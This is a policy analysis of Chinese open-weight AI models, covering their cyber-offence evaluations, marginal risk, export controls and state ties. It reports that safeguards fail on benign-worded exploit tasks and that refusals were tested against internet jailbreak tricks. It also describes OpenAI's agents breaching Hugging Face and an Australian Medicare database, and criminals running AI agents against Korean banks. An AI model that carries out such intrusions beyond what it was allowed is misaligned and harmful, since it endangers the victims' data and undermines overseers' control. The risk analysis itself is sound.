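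### What the comparisons leave out

In both of CAISI's comparisons of hacking ability, the one for GLM-5.2 and the joint one for K3, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off so that testers could measure the most each model could do. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all the models, including the Chinese ones, kept their trained refusals. AISI does not state which safeguards were active on the closed models in its own comparison, but it reports that safeguards barely interfered with testing the open ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but its refusals did not last.

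This is the right design for measuring ability, but an attacker chooses between the public version of an American model, which has its safeguards on, and GLM-5.2, whose safeguards the attacker can remove. So GLM-5.2 could be four months behind in ability and still give a criminal as much useful help as the American model, or more.

CAISI looked at this second comparison on a small scale, using American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added tricks from the internet for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench that contained no malicious wording. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. Many of these tasks are also routine work for honest security testers, so it is hard to train a model to refuse them without making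 it useless to defenders. A closed developer can partly get round the problem by checking who its customers are, but nobody checks who downloads open weights.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the danger the release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. A very capable model can add little danger if attackers already had something as good.

A worked example shows why the usual way of describing a release, as so many months behind another model, says little about its marginal risk. Rate every model by the month in which the best closed model first reached the same ability, so that a model at level 15 can do what the best closed model could do in month 15. Let r be the level of a new open-weight release, and o the level of the best open-weight model already available. Let g be the level of help that attackers can get from closed models despite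 their safeguards. The release then adds this much to attackers' abilities:

max(0, r − max(o, g))

The numbers below are invented, and the best closed model is at level 20 throughout.

| Release | r | o | g | Added ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five months behind a well-guarded closed model, with no good open-weight rival | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| One month behind another open-weight model | 14 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
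| Five months behind a closed model whose safeguards have failed | 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The release that trails by five months adds more risk than the one that trails by one month, because attackers could already download the model that the second one trails. The last row describes the same release as the first, but with weaker safeguards on another developer's product. Marginal risk therefore depends a good deal on how well closed developers guard their models. If criminals can get what they want from a closed model, withholding the weights of an equally capable one achieves little.

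The formula leaves out price, privacy and convenience. A release that scores zero may still help attackers if it runs on smaller machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3. The formula also leaves out timing. If another developer was about to publish an equally good model two months later, the first release only brought the danger forward by two months. This weakens the case against any one release, although each developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

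In the joint test, K3 raised the best result for an open-weight model in The Last Ones from step 11 to step 17, an improvement on GLM-5.2. Four closed models on general sale had already completed the whole attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. How much K3 added compared with those models depends on whether their safeguards would have stopped a criminal from running such an attack, which the test couldn't measure.

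Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from a weaker model they can run in private than from a stronger one behind a service with safeguards. Criminal hacking is divided among specialists, some of whom break in and sell the access to others, and he doubts that any single task holds it back. He thinks an assistant that could work semi-autonomously across all the tasks, with a person checking in now and then, would change it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports similar worries among security researchers about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled.

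Saxe's argument fits the first row of the table, and it is persuasive as long as closed services are well guarded. Attackers can sometimes fool closed models, and the argument would be weaker if they could do so routinely.

Judging releases one at a time can miss how much the total risk has grown. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model one level better than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added only one level, but an official who approves every release will have approved a rise of ten levels. The baseline never falls back, because nobody can recall the earlier models. Marginal risk is a good way to compare two releases, but a government that wants to limit total risk has to set a maximum in advance.

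The formula has no term for the developer's nationality. Publishing a model raises o for everyone, whether the developer is Chinese or American, and so reduces the marginal risk of the next release from either country.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Releasing weights is irreversible, so precautions are best taken beforehand, and Z.ai took limited ones with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. The reporters Baptista and Chen noted that the company's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

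Delay lets partners use the new model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have the model. It also lets the developer decide to keep the weights secret if the results are alarming. Two weeks is short for either purpose. AISI described a gap of several months as a short window for defenders, and many organisations take more than two weeks to install a fix once it is written.

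Z.ai said it had added several protections, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The first two are most useful on a service that Z.ai runs. Once the company published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, anyone hosting the model could remove those two and weaken the third. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic took a more lasting approach with their models most capable of hacking, by requiring organisations to register before using them. A developer cannot enforce that requirement after publishing a model's weights.

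### Whether defenders gain as much

Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter argue that published weights help defenders, who need models as good as the attackers' and would use them to detect and simulate attacks. The signatories also say that many teams working with open models would find and repair more flaws.

This argument is convincing about tools, but less so about whether they must be open. A bank could defend itself with a closed model if the developer let it, and schemes such as Glasswing exist to provide that access. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose the members. Large software companies get in early, and a small savings bank may never hear of the scheme. Publishing the weights removes the need to choose, but it also gives attackers access.

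In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face investigated using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An investigator has to give the model the attacker's code and the victim's internal records. A company may not want to send this material to an outside service, and a closed model's filters might mistake it for an attack in progress. A downloaded model avoids both problems. A closed model might still have done as well in this case, but Hugging Face made use of the same privacy that makes open-weight models attractive to criminals.

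The Hugging Face breach supports the signatories' point that closed models also fail. So does a second incident, which involved models whose weights had not been published. In September, Australian officials revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked a Medicare database containing the personal data of most Australians, and that the company had taken weeks to tell them (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

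Showing that closed models can do harm doesn't show that publishing weights is harmless. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI changed its rules so that it would notify victims sooner, and it can correct or withdraw the model. It couldn't correct or withdraw copies that people were running privately. The letter also compares open models with open-source software, which volunteers around the world inspect and repair. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see what a line does, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Also, a repair to a web server protects everyone who installs it, but repairing a published model's safeguards doesn't stop someone who prefers the unrepaired copy from using it.

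Whether attackers or defenders gain more from equal access to tools probably depends on the field. In computer security, defenders could win, because a model that finds a flaw can help write the patch within hours. An analysis in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments would do better to strengthen their own systems and those of private companies. That advice is sound even for people who want to slow the spread of such models, since by AISI's figures they have months at most.

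Biology has no equivalent of a quick software patch, which is why Amodei thinks it may favour attackers. Any such advantage depends only on the model being good enough to help them, not on its being Chinese or even very advanced. If he is right, the letter's argument could hold for hacking but fail for biology, so a model might be unsafe to publish even if it poses little hacking risk.

There is much less evidence on biological risks than on hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than American models. CAISI measured whether and how fully the model answered but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much a would-be attacker would learn. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Amodei's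 argument therefore depends on his plausible account of how long it takes to defend against a virus and on a forecast of what models will be able to do.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In the best-documented case of criminals using Chinese open-weight models, somebody began breaking into South Korean banks in late September 2026. Smalley calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including about 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

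CrowdStrike, an American security firm that had signed the industry letter, traced the attacks to servers the attacker controlled and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders open to anyone who found them. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that these folders contained the settings of an AI hacking tool called ARTEX and records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running AI agents. ARTEX's main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also ran sessions with GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about a month, and with Grok 4.6, which the American company xAI sells as a service.

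ARTEX is a security tool, not a model. 정 (2026) explains in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that a Chinese security engineer wrote it to help organisations find weaknesses in their own networks, and that users can run it with Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. It won a Chinese contest for AI attack and defence tools in September. Its source code was public, so anyone could adapt it.

The AI seems to have added speed more than power. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The attacker did not breach the banks' core systems, but got in through weaker supporting systems, such as a service that let loan brokers check the progress of applications. The damage was small by recent Korean standards,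 since a breach at the retailer Coupang the year before had affected 33 million people. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now made hacking easy even for people without special skills, but this attacker may have had some, since in one session the user asked for help with a security researcher's CV.

CrowdStrike has not linked the attack to any known group. It believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The evidence is the Chinese-language tool and prompts, and questions about where to sell stolen Korean data. This does not prove that the Chinese state or Chinese models were behind the attack. Lim warned against blaming China based on a Chinese-language tool that people anywhere could download.

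The attack may not have needed open weights, although the House chairmen's use of it suggests that it did. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to AI models. If so, the attacker was sending requests to someone else's server, as customers of closed models do. If DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and sold the same access with the same weak checks, the attack could have gone ahead unchanged. The use of Grok also suggests that the attack did not depend on open weights. Some headlines also named Claude, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, and the published findings do not establish that Anthropic's own model was used.

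There are two reasons not to dismiss publication as a source of danger. The reseller may have been running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model, in which case the attacker indirectly depended on open weights. And if DeepSeek had noticed the attacks and cut the reseller off, the attacker could have moved to another host, and DeepSeek could not have prevented it. On the evidence so far, the breaches did not require published weights, but publication would have made them much harder to stop.

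Of everything published openly, ARTEX itself may have mattered most. After the breaches, its developer added a rule against malicious use and then closed the source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub disappeared, but copies already downloaded would still run. On 29 October CrowdStrike described a worldwide espionage campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda, using "Panda" as its label for hackers it links to China. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model, largely the same tools the bank thief used.

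## How closely Chinese developers are tied to the state

Amodei thinks the backing of an authoritarian state matters far more than whether a developer publishes its weights, but he does not say what the backing consists of. The House chairmen say that Chinese developers "answer to Beijing", which is a claim about control rather than help. A government can control a company without helping it, or fund a company that still decides for itself what to build. Control lets a government obtain an existing model, while help, such as money or computing power, can make the next model better. Help should be the main concern for someone who fears that China will overtake the United States, and control for someone who fears hidden behaviour in a model.

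"State backing" can refer to at least seven ties. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

1. The developer works under the state's jurisdiction, so its police, courts and regulators can reach the company's staff and property.
2. The law obliges the developer to help the intelligence services.
3. The developer must register its models and follow rules about what they produce.
4. Public funds subsidise the developer or invest in it.
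5. State bodies hold enough shares to have a say in how it is run.
6. The developer works for the armed forces.
7. Officials decide what it builds, or whether it may release it.

The ranking is approximate. A city fund with a small stake may have less influence than a regulator that can delay a product, and a company can work for the army without any state shareholders.

### What Chinese law asks of every developer

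Jurisdiction alone is weak evidence of close ties to the state, because every company has a home government that can fine it, search its offices and arrest its staff. People who think Chinese companies are a special case usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens, not just AI developers such as DeepSeek, to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts", in the translation Remler uses. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help.

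Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help Chinese intelligence agencies goes. The Chinese text of the National Intelligence Law says that people must help "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not allow the agencies to make a manufacturer plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little when a company had no practical way to resist the government.

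Remler sides with the sceptics, writing that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space" to refuse the party. The Zhong Lun lawyers would dispute the claim about legal basis. The claim about political space is harder to rebut, but it doesn't depend on the 2017 law, since the party would have the same power without it. The best evidence would be how companies behave when officials make demands, but this is scarce because Article 7 also requires people to keep secret what they know of intelligence work. A shortage of public cases would therefore prove little, since a company that had helped could not say so.

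A duty to give the state a model's weights is redundant once the developer has published them on Hugging Face. A duty to share information with the state matters more for unreleased models and for the records of customers who use the developer's servers.

The rules written specifically for AI are less ambiguous. Remler describes regulations from 2022 and 2023 that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". They also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters (weights). If regulators use that power in full, they don't need the intelligence law to obtain a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a central register of AI products offered to the public, and developers must supply documents and pass a security assessment before launching a product.

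These rules give officials power over how Chinese models answer political questions. But they are weak evidence of state backing, because complying with them takes a developer time and money and doesn't make its models more capable.

### Money, shares and military work

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China claims that subsidised computing and money from state funds and state-owned shareholders keep the leading Chinese developers going despite heavy losses, while they charge prices too low for American developers to match easily.

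Meinhardt and colleagues, writing eleven months earlier, described a varied field of start-ups, technology giants and university laboratories with different plans for making money. They thought government support had contributed substantially to the success of open-weight models, but that most of it had gone into creating good conditions rather than subsidising developers. The state trained large numbers of engineers, paid for research and helped build computing centres that AI companies could use. Some local governments had begun offering money and other help to organisations that worked with open-source communities.

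The two accounts differ less than they appear to. The state helps developers by training engineers and building computing centres, and cheap computing is valuable to companies that cannot buy enough chips. But the chairmen write about "leading PRC developers" as a group, and the Stanford survey shows that this is too broad. It describes the funding of four developers and names state investors in only one.

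Even with state help, Chinese companies also spend far less on AI than American ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a study by Cheung and Wang (2026) for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites an estimate that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage because he was trying to raise money, but the spending figures are consistent with his claim.

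An army can use an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. If an army unit buys a server with a DeepSeek model installed, the seller may be a contractor who downloaded the model for free, and DeepSeek may never have heard of the sale. Procurement records that name a model show that the army uses it, but showing that the developer works for the army requires a contract with the company, a joint project, or staff who serve both. ChatBIT, for example, was built on Meta's Llama, and nobody concluded from it that Meta worked for the PLA.

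### Four developers compared

Z.ai has the most documented ties. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, and Meinhardt and colleagues list state entities among its investors, alongside Alibaba and Tencent. It has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. The House report has an annex called "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". Zhipu is the company's former name, and the Cyberspace Force is the branch of the Chinese military responsible for cyber operations. The title alone makes this the most specific public allegation of a military link against any of the four. But the annex is no more than a page long, and the committees put other material in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot weigh everything the committees saw. Z.ai belongs near the top of the scale if it built tools for the Cyberspace Force, but it is in the same position as DeepSeek if the force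 merely runs GLM models that anyone can download.

Outsiders have found little evidence that the state helped DeepSeek at the start. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund that also funded it. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support", and that senior politicians took notice only after its V3 model, released in December 2024, had attracted wide attention among AI researchers. China's premier, Li Qiang, then invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium.

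The state has since moved closer to DeepSeek. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of its models into their systems, and state media described arrangements for passing the agencies' experience back to the company's engineers. According to press reports, the authorities also restricted travel by some of its executives, which a government that was only a customer would not need to do. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both private-sector companies (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). DeepSeek therefore looks like a company that the state did not build but now uses and watches closely.

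Moonshot AI has the fewest documented ties to the state, which weakens the case for treating Kimi K3 as the leading example of state-backed AI. Its known investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and the Stanford survey lists no state body among them, though its list may not be complete. Reports of the Commerce Ministry's meetings with AI companies in July 2026 mention Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai but not Moonshot. The White House accused Moonshot of theft, but a company can commit theft without its government's help. Moonshot is subject to Chinese law like the other developers, so the state could probably obtain K3's successor if it wanted to. That legal power is evidence of state control over Moonshot, but there is little public evidence of state help.

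Alibaba, a publicly traded company worth about $380 billion at the end of 2025, funds its models from its large business. It is also the clearest example of what the state can do to a private company. Meinhardt and colleagues note that it was the most prominent target of the campaign against Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020. Military units use its models, as they do DeepSeek's, according to procurement records. Yet Alibaba's management seems to make its own decisions about releases. It publishes most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal dispute in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to release the weights in full and managers were more concerned about revenue. Such a dispute would have been unlikely if officials had been making the decision.

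| | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction, duty to assist, rules for models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State money or shareholders | State entities among its investors | Little or none in its early years | None named by Meinhardt and colleagues | Pays for AI from its own business |
| Military | Subject of an annex to the House report | Units use its models | No comparable evidence | Units use its models |
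| Official say over releases | At the July 2026 talks | Registered for open release, October 2026 | Published K3 weeks after reports of the talks | At the July 2026 talks |

The bottom row changed most during 2026, and it is relevant to the broader claim that Chinese companies publish their weights because Beijing wants them to.

### Whether open release is a state strategy

The House committees' report calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. As evidence, the committees' chairmen cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers would find it hard to leave.

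An essay in Lawfare compares China's release of open-weight models with its earlier export of subsidised telecoms equipment. According to the essay, open weights now give poorer countries an important technology almost for free and give Chinese companies a way into those markets. The comparison fits a government that buys a whole system from a Chinese cloud company better than it fits Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers and needs nothing further from Alibaba.

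Cheung and Wang also call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy" and give the most detailed account of what Beijing gains. When a developer publishes a model, foreign programmers improve it, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the model, reducing reliance on Nvidia's software. Beijing also gains diplomatically. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, has written approvingly that countries that accept Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

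Cheung and Wang add that the Chinese government, banks and army need a model's weights to run it offline and train it on classified data. That gives Beijing a good reason to reject foreign closed models, but it does little to justify publishing weights, because a Chinese developer could give its own government a private copy.

Beijing benefits from open release and has said that it wants more of it, but it may not have caused it. The order of events suggests that the companies moved first. Z.ai's best model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from it. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, began publishing weights in June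 2025. The State Council's phrase about international influence appears to come from its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, seven months after R1. Beijing had praised open source in a national AI plan in 2017, but large Chinese companies kept building closed models for years afterwards.

The companies also had their own reasons to publish their models. Li said that as a Chinese company Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market, because otherwise "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which customers send requests to a developer's servers). Foreign customers who don't trust a new company can run an open model themselves. Graham Webster, one of Meinhardt's co-authors, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how publishing could help them attract investors and staff, as well as ease their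 shortage of chips.

If officials had imposed open release on the whole industry, companies should behave similarly, but ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, keeps its Doubao models closed. The House committees see a turn to "monetization" in new licences with terms like K3's for large commercial users. Such terms would fit a state plan to make customers dependent and then charge them, but they would equally fit a start-up that needs revenue. On balance, Beijing seems to have adopted a commercial practice that suited it. It encourages the practice and may reward it, but there is little public evidence that it ordered any of the best-known releases.

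### Beijing's unease in 2026

During 2026 Beijing considered restricting open release, which it would have had no reason to do if open release were simply an instrument of Chinese power. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that a serious accident or a new threat to national security might lead the government to limit open models quickly. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking worried Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

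Chinese legal scholars were already discussing limits. At a meeting held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology, but would need a security assessment and export approval for frontier technology. In principle, they would not publish technology that involved national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons. These were academics' proposals, but Cheung and Wang note that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same logic to the public.

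In early July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought that as open-weight models approached the abilities of Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release. The talks were continuing two weeks later, when the Financial Times reported that regulators were also consulting chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

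Between those two reports, on 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world should "encourage open source and openness". The next of his four views on AI was to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure security and controllability". He also called for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy documents often pair development with security in this way. Moonshot had announced K3 the day before, and some listeners took the speech as official approval for releasing such models. Webster thinks they misread it, and that the speech showed the government wanted both development and security but had not decided how to balance them.

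Webster also infers that Chinese officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, and did not. The inference is reasonable, but officials were still arguing about the rules in July and may not have reached a decision before K3 came out. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a different explanation. Few people have the computing power to use the largest models in a way that could threaten China, the engineer said, and the United States, which does, already has better ones. This argument is weaker for GLM-5.3, which is much smaller and so needs less computing power.

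Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind. Even with a good model, anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online must get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change Beijing's mind.

The draft rules that followed did cover cyberattacks. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find security flaws. The commerce ministry's spokesperson warned of harm if "non-state actors" obtained such tools. This is publication risk,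 and the spokesperson described it in much the same terms as Amodei.

Stan reports that the CCTV account later explained the thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would exceed the parameter threshold. K3 itself is exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The draft would ban the export of any model trained on what the state calls "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

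The controls are surprisingly lenient towards open release. A company that wants to publish a restricted AI technology would receive an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as approval practically on filing. The controls cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines, but not selling access through an API, an app or a website. The ministry probably does not see publication as the main danger, since it made publication one of the easiest ways to send a model abroad. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the ministries had listened to the main companies beforehand, which may help explain this leniency.

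Even an automatic licence gives officials a chance to refuse. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. From 16 October until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list. The ministries' announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), requires them to state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale to a known buyer much better than the release of a file that anyone can download.

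DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have gone through the process. On 22 October the CCTV account said that both had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had commented when Stan reported this, so the only source was a state outlet with an interest in calming foreign customers. If its account is accurate, approval took less than a week. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

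These rules move the largest Chinese models up the scale of state ties. Moonshot released K3 in July without any known approval from the Commerce Ministry, but a developer that publishes a comparable model under the October rules does so with the state's knowledge and, once the list is final, with its licence. The state can then block a release, but nothing in the draft orders a company to publish. American businesses that build on Chinese models now have to allow for the possibility that the next version will not be released.

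### American laboratories and their government

American developers also work for their government, as defenders of Chinese models can fairly object. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can also secretly order American service providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. On the scale used here, several American laboratories have better-documented military ties than Moonshot does.

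The usual reply is that an American company can refuse the government and go to court, as Anthropic did in early 2026. It would not let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it sued when the department declared it a supply chain risk. Remler contrasts technology "built under the rule of law" with a system that tolerates no independent centres of power. Alibaba probably could not sue the PLA and stay in business.

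This difference is real, but the episode also shows that refusal can be expensive. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that Washington can stop an American company's sales too. A right to sue also helps only a company that wants to resist, and a laboratory that welcomes military work does not. The Commerce Ministry's consultations suggest that Chinese companies have some influence, and Remler himself says that "practical friction" slows the army's use of commercial AI.

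The reply is most useful for judging which government an AI company could restrain. It is less useful to a business in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to know whether a foreign state could read its data, since Section 702 is meant for collecting the communications of people outside the United States. Such a business would have reason to distrust both American and Chinese closed models, and to prefer a model whose weights it could run locally.

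## The danger of an authoritarian state reaching the frontier

Beijing's hold over Chinese developers would matter less if the government had little to gain from having the world's strongest AI. Amodei thinks it has an enormous amount to gain. His case for putting this danger ahead of all others rests on four premises:

1. A government with the strongest AI could gain lasting military superiority, or repress its own people more deeply than any government can today.
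2. It could do so whether or not the developer published the model.
3. Reaching the frontier takes advanced chips, which China cannot yet make in sufficient numbers.
4. Distilling American models lets Chinese developers come close to the frontier with fewer chips.

If a government can do such harm with an unpublished model, the danger comes from the state, not the release. The claims about chips and distillation explain why Amodei wants to restrict those two things instead of banning models.

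### What the strongest AI would give a government

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of copies of an AI that outthinks human experts. He argues that if one country's armed forces controlled such a system and no other country had its equal, nobody could defend themselves. The system could direct swarms of armed drones and plan strategy better than any general staff. At home, it could read everyone's messages, list the people who disagree with the government and write propaganda for each of them. Autocrats today need police and soldiers to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do, whereas machines might carry out any order.

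Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI this way, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance system that it has already used against the Uyghurs.

Outsiders have documented more modest uses. According to Remler, the Chinese army, industrial companies and surveillance operators all adopted DeepSeek-R1 quickly. In one set of procurement records from 2023 and 2024, 70% of the organisations that won AI contracts from the army were not traditional arms manufacturers and reported no state ownership. Remler thinks Chinese models are good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning, but not yet with weapons in battle. Large models need too much power for a drone's computer, a link to a distant data centre is too slow for a fast-moving weapon, and today's models work poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are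 damaged. He regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that smaller models may help to solve.

Chinese hackers also appear to have used American AI. Remler cites a report in which Anthropic described how an attacker, probably Chinese, had used its system to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attacker was using its service. If the attacker had run a Chinese model on its own machines, no American company could have noticed the campaign or cut it off.

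These uses fall far short of permanent military superiority. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Amodei argues that a slight advantage might grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, until nobody could catch up with the leader. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind, since a strong enough AI might locate their submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He admits that these things may turn out to be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. The stakes are a good reason for caution, but they don't show how likely permanent superiority is.

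The argument depends mostly on a small lead growing into a runaway one, because otherwise a government three months ahead would have only a three-month advantage. By September, Amodei believed this process had started. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. If he is right, the effect currently favours the United States, which has better models and more chips.

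Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes a different step in the argument, which is how fast an army can adopt AI. Anthropic argued in a May paper that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Ding replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that armies have never absorbed a general-purpose technology so fast. Electricity took decades to change them, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is worse than the United States at putting inventions to use. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and he has found in his own research that China's army and civilian industry share technology less efficiently than their American counterparts.

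Ding's history is a reason for caution about claims measured in weeks, but the American armed forces seem to have adopted AI faster than that history suggests. Remler cites reports that Claude helped choose targets in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Software that sorts intelligence needs no new factories or power lines, so it may spread faster than electricity did. But Ding considers the American military better at adopting technology, so the example doesn't show that the PLA could do the same.

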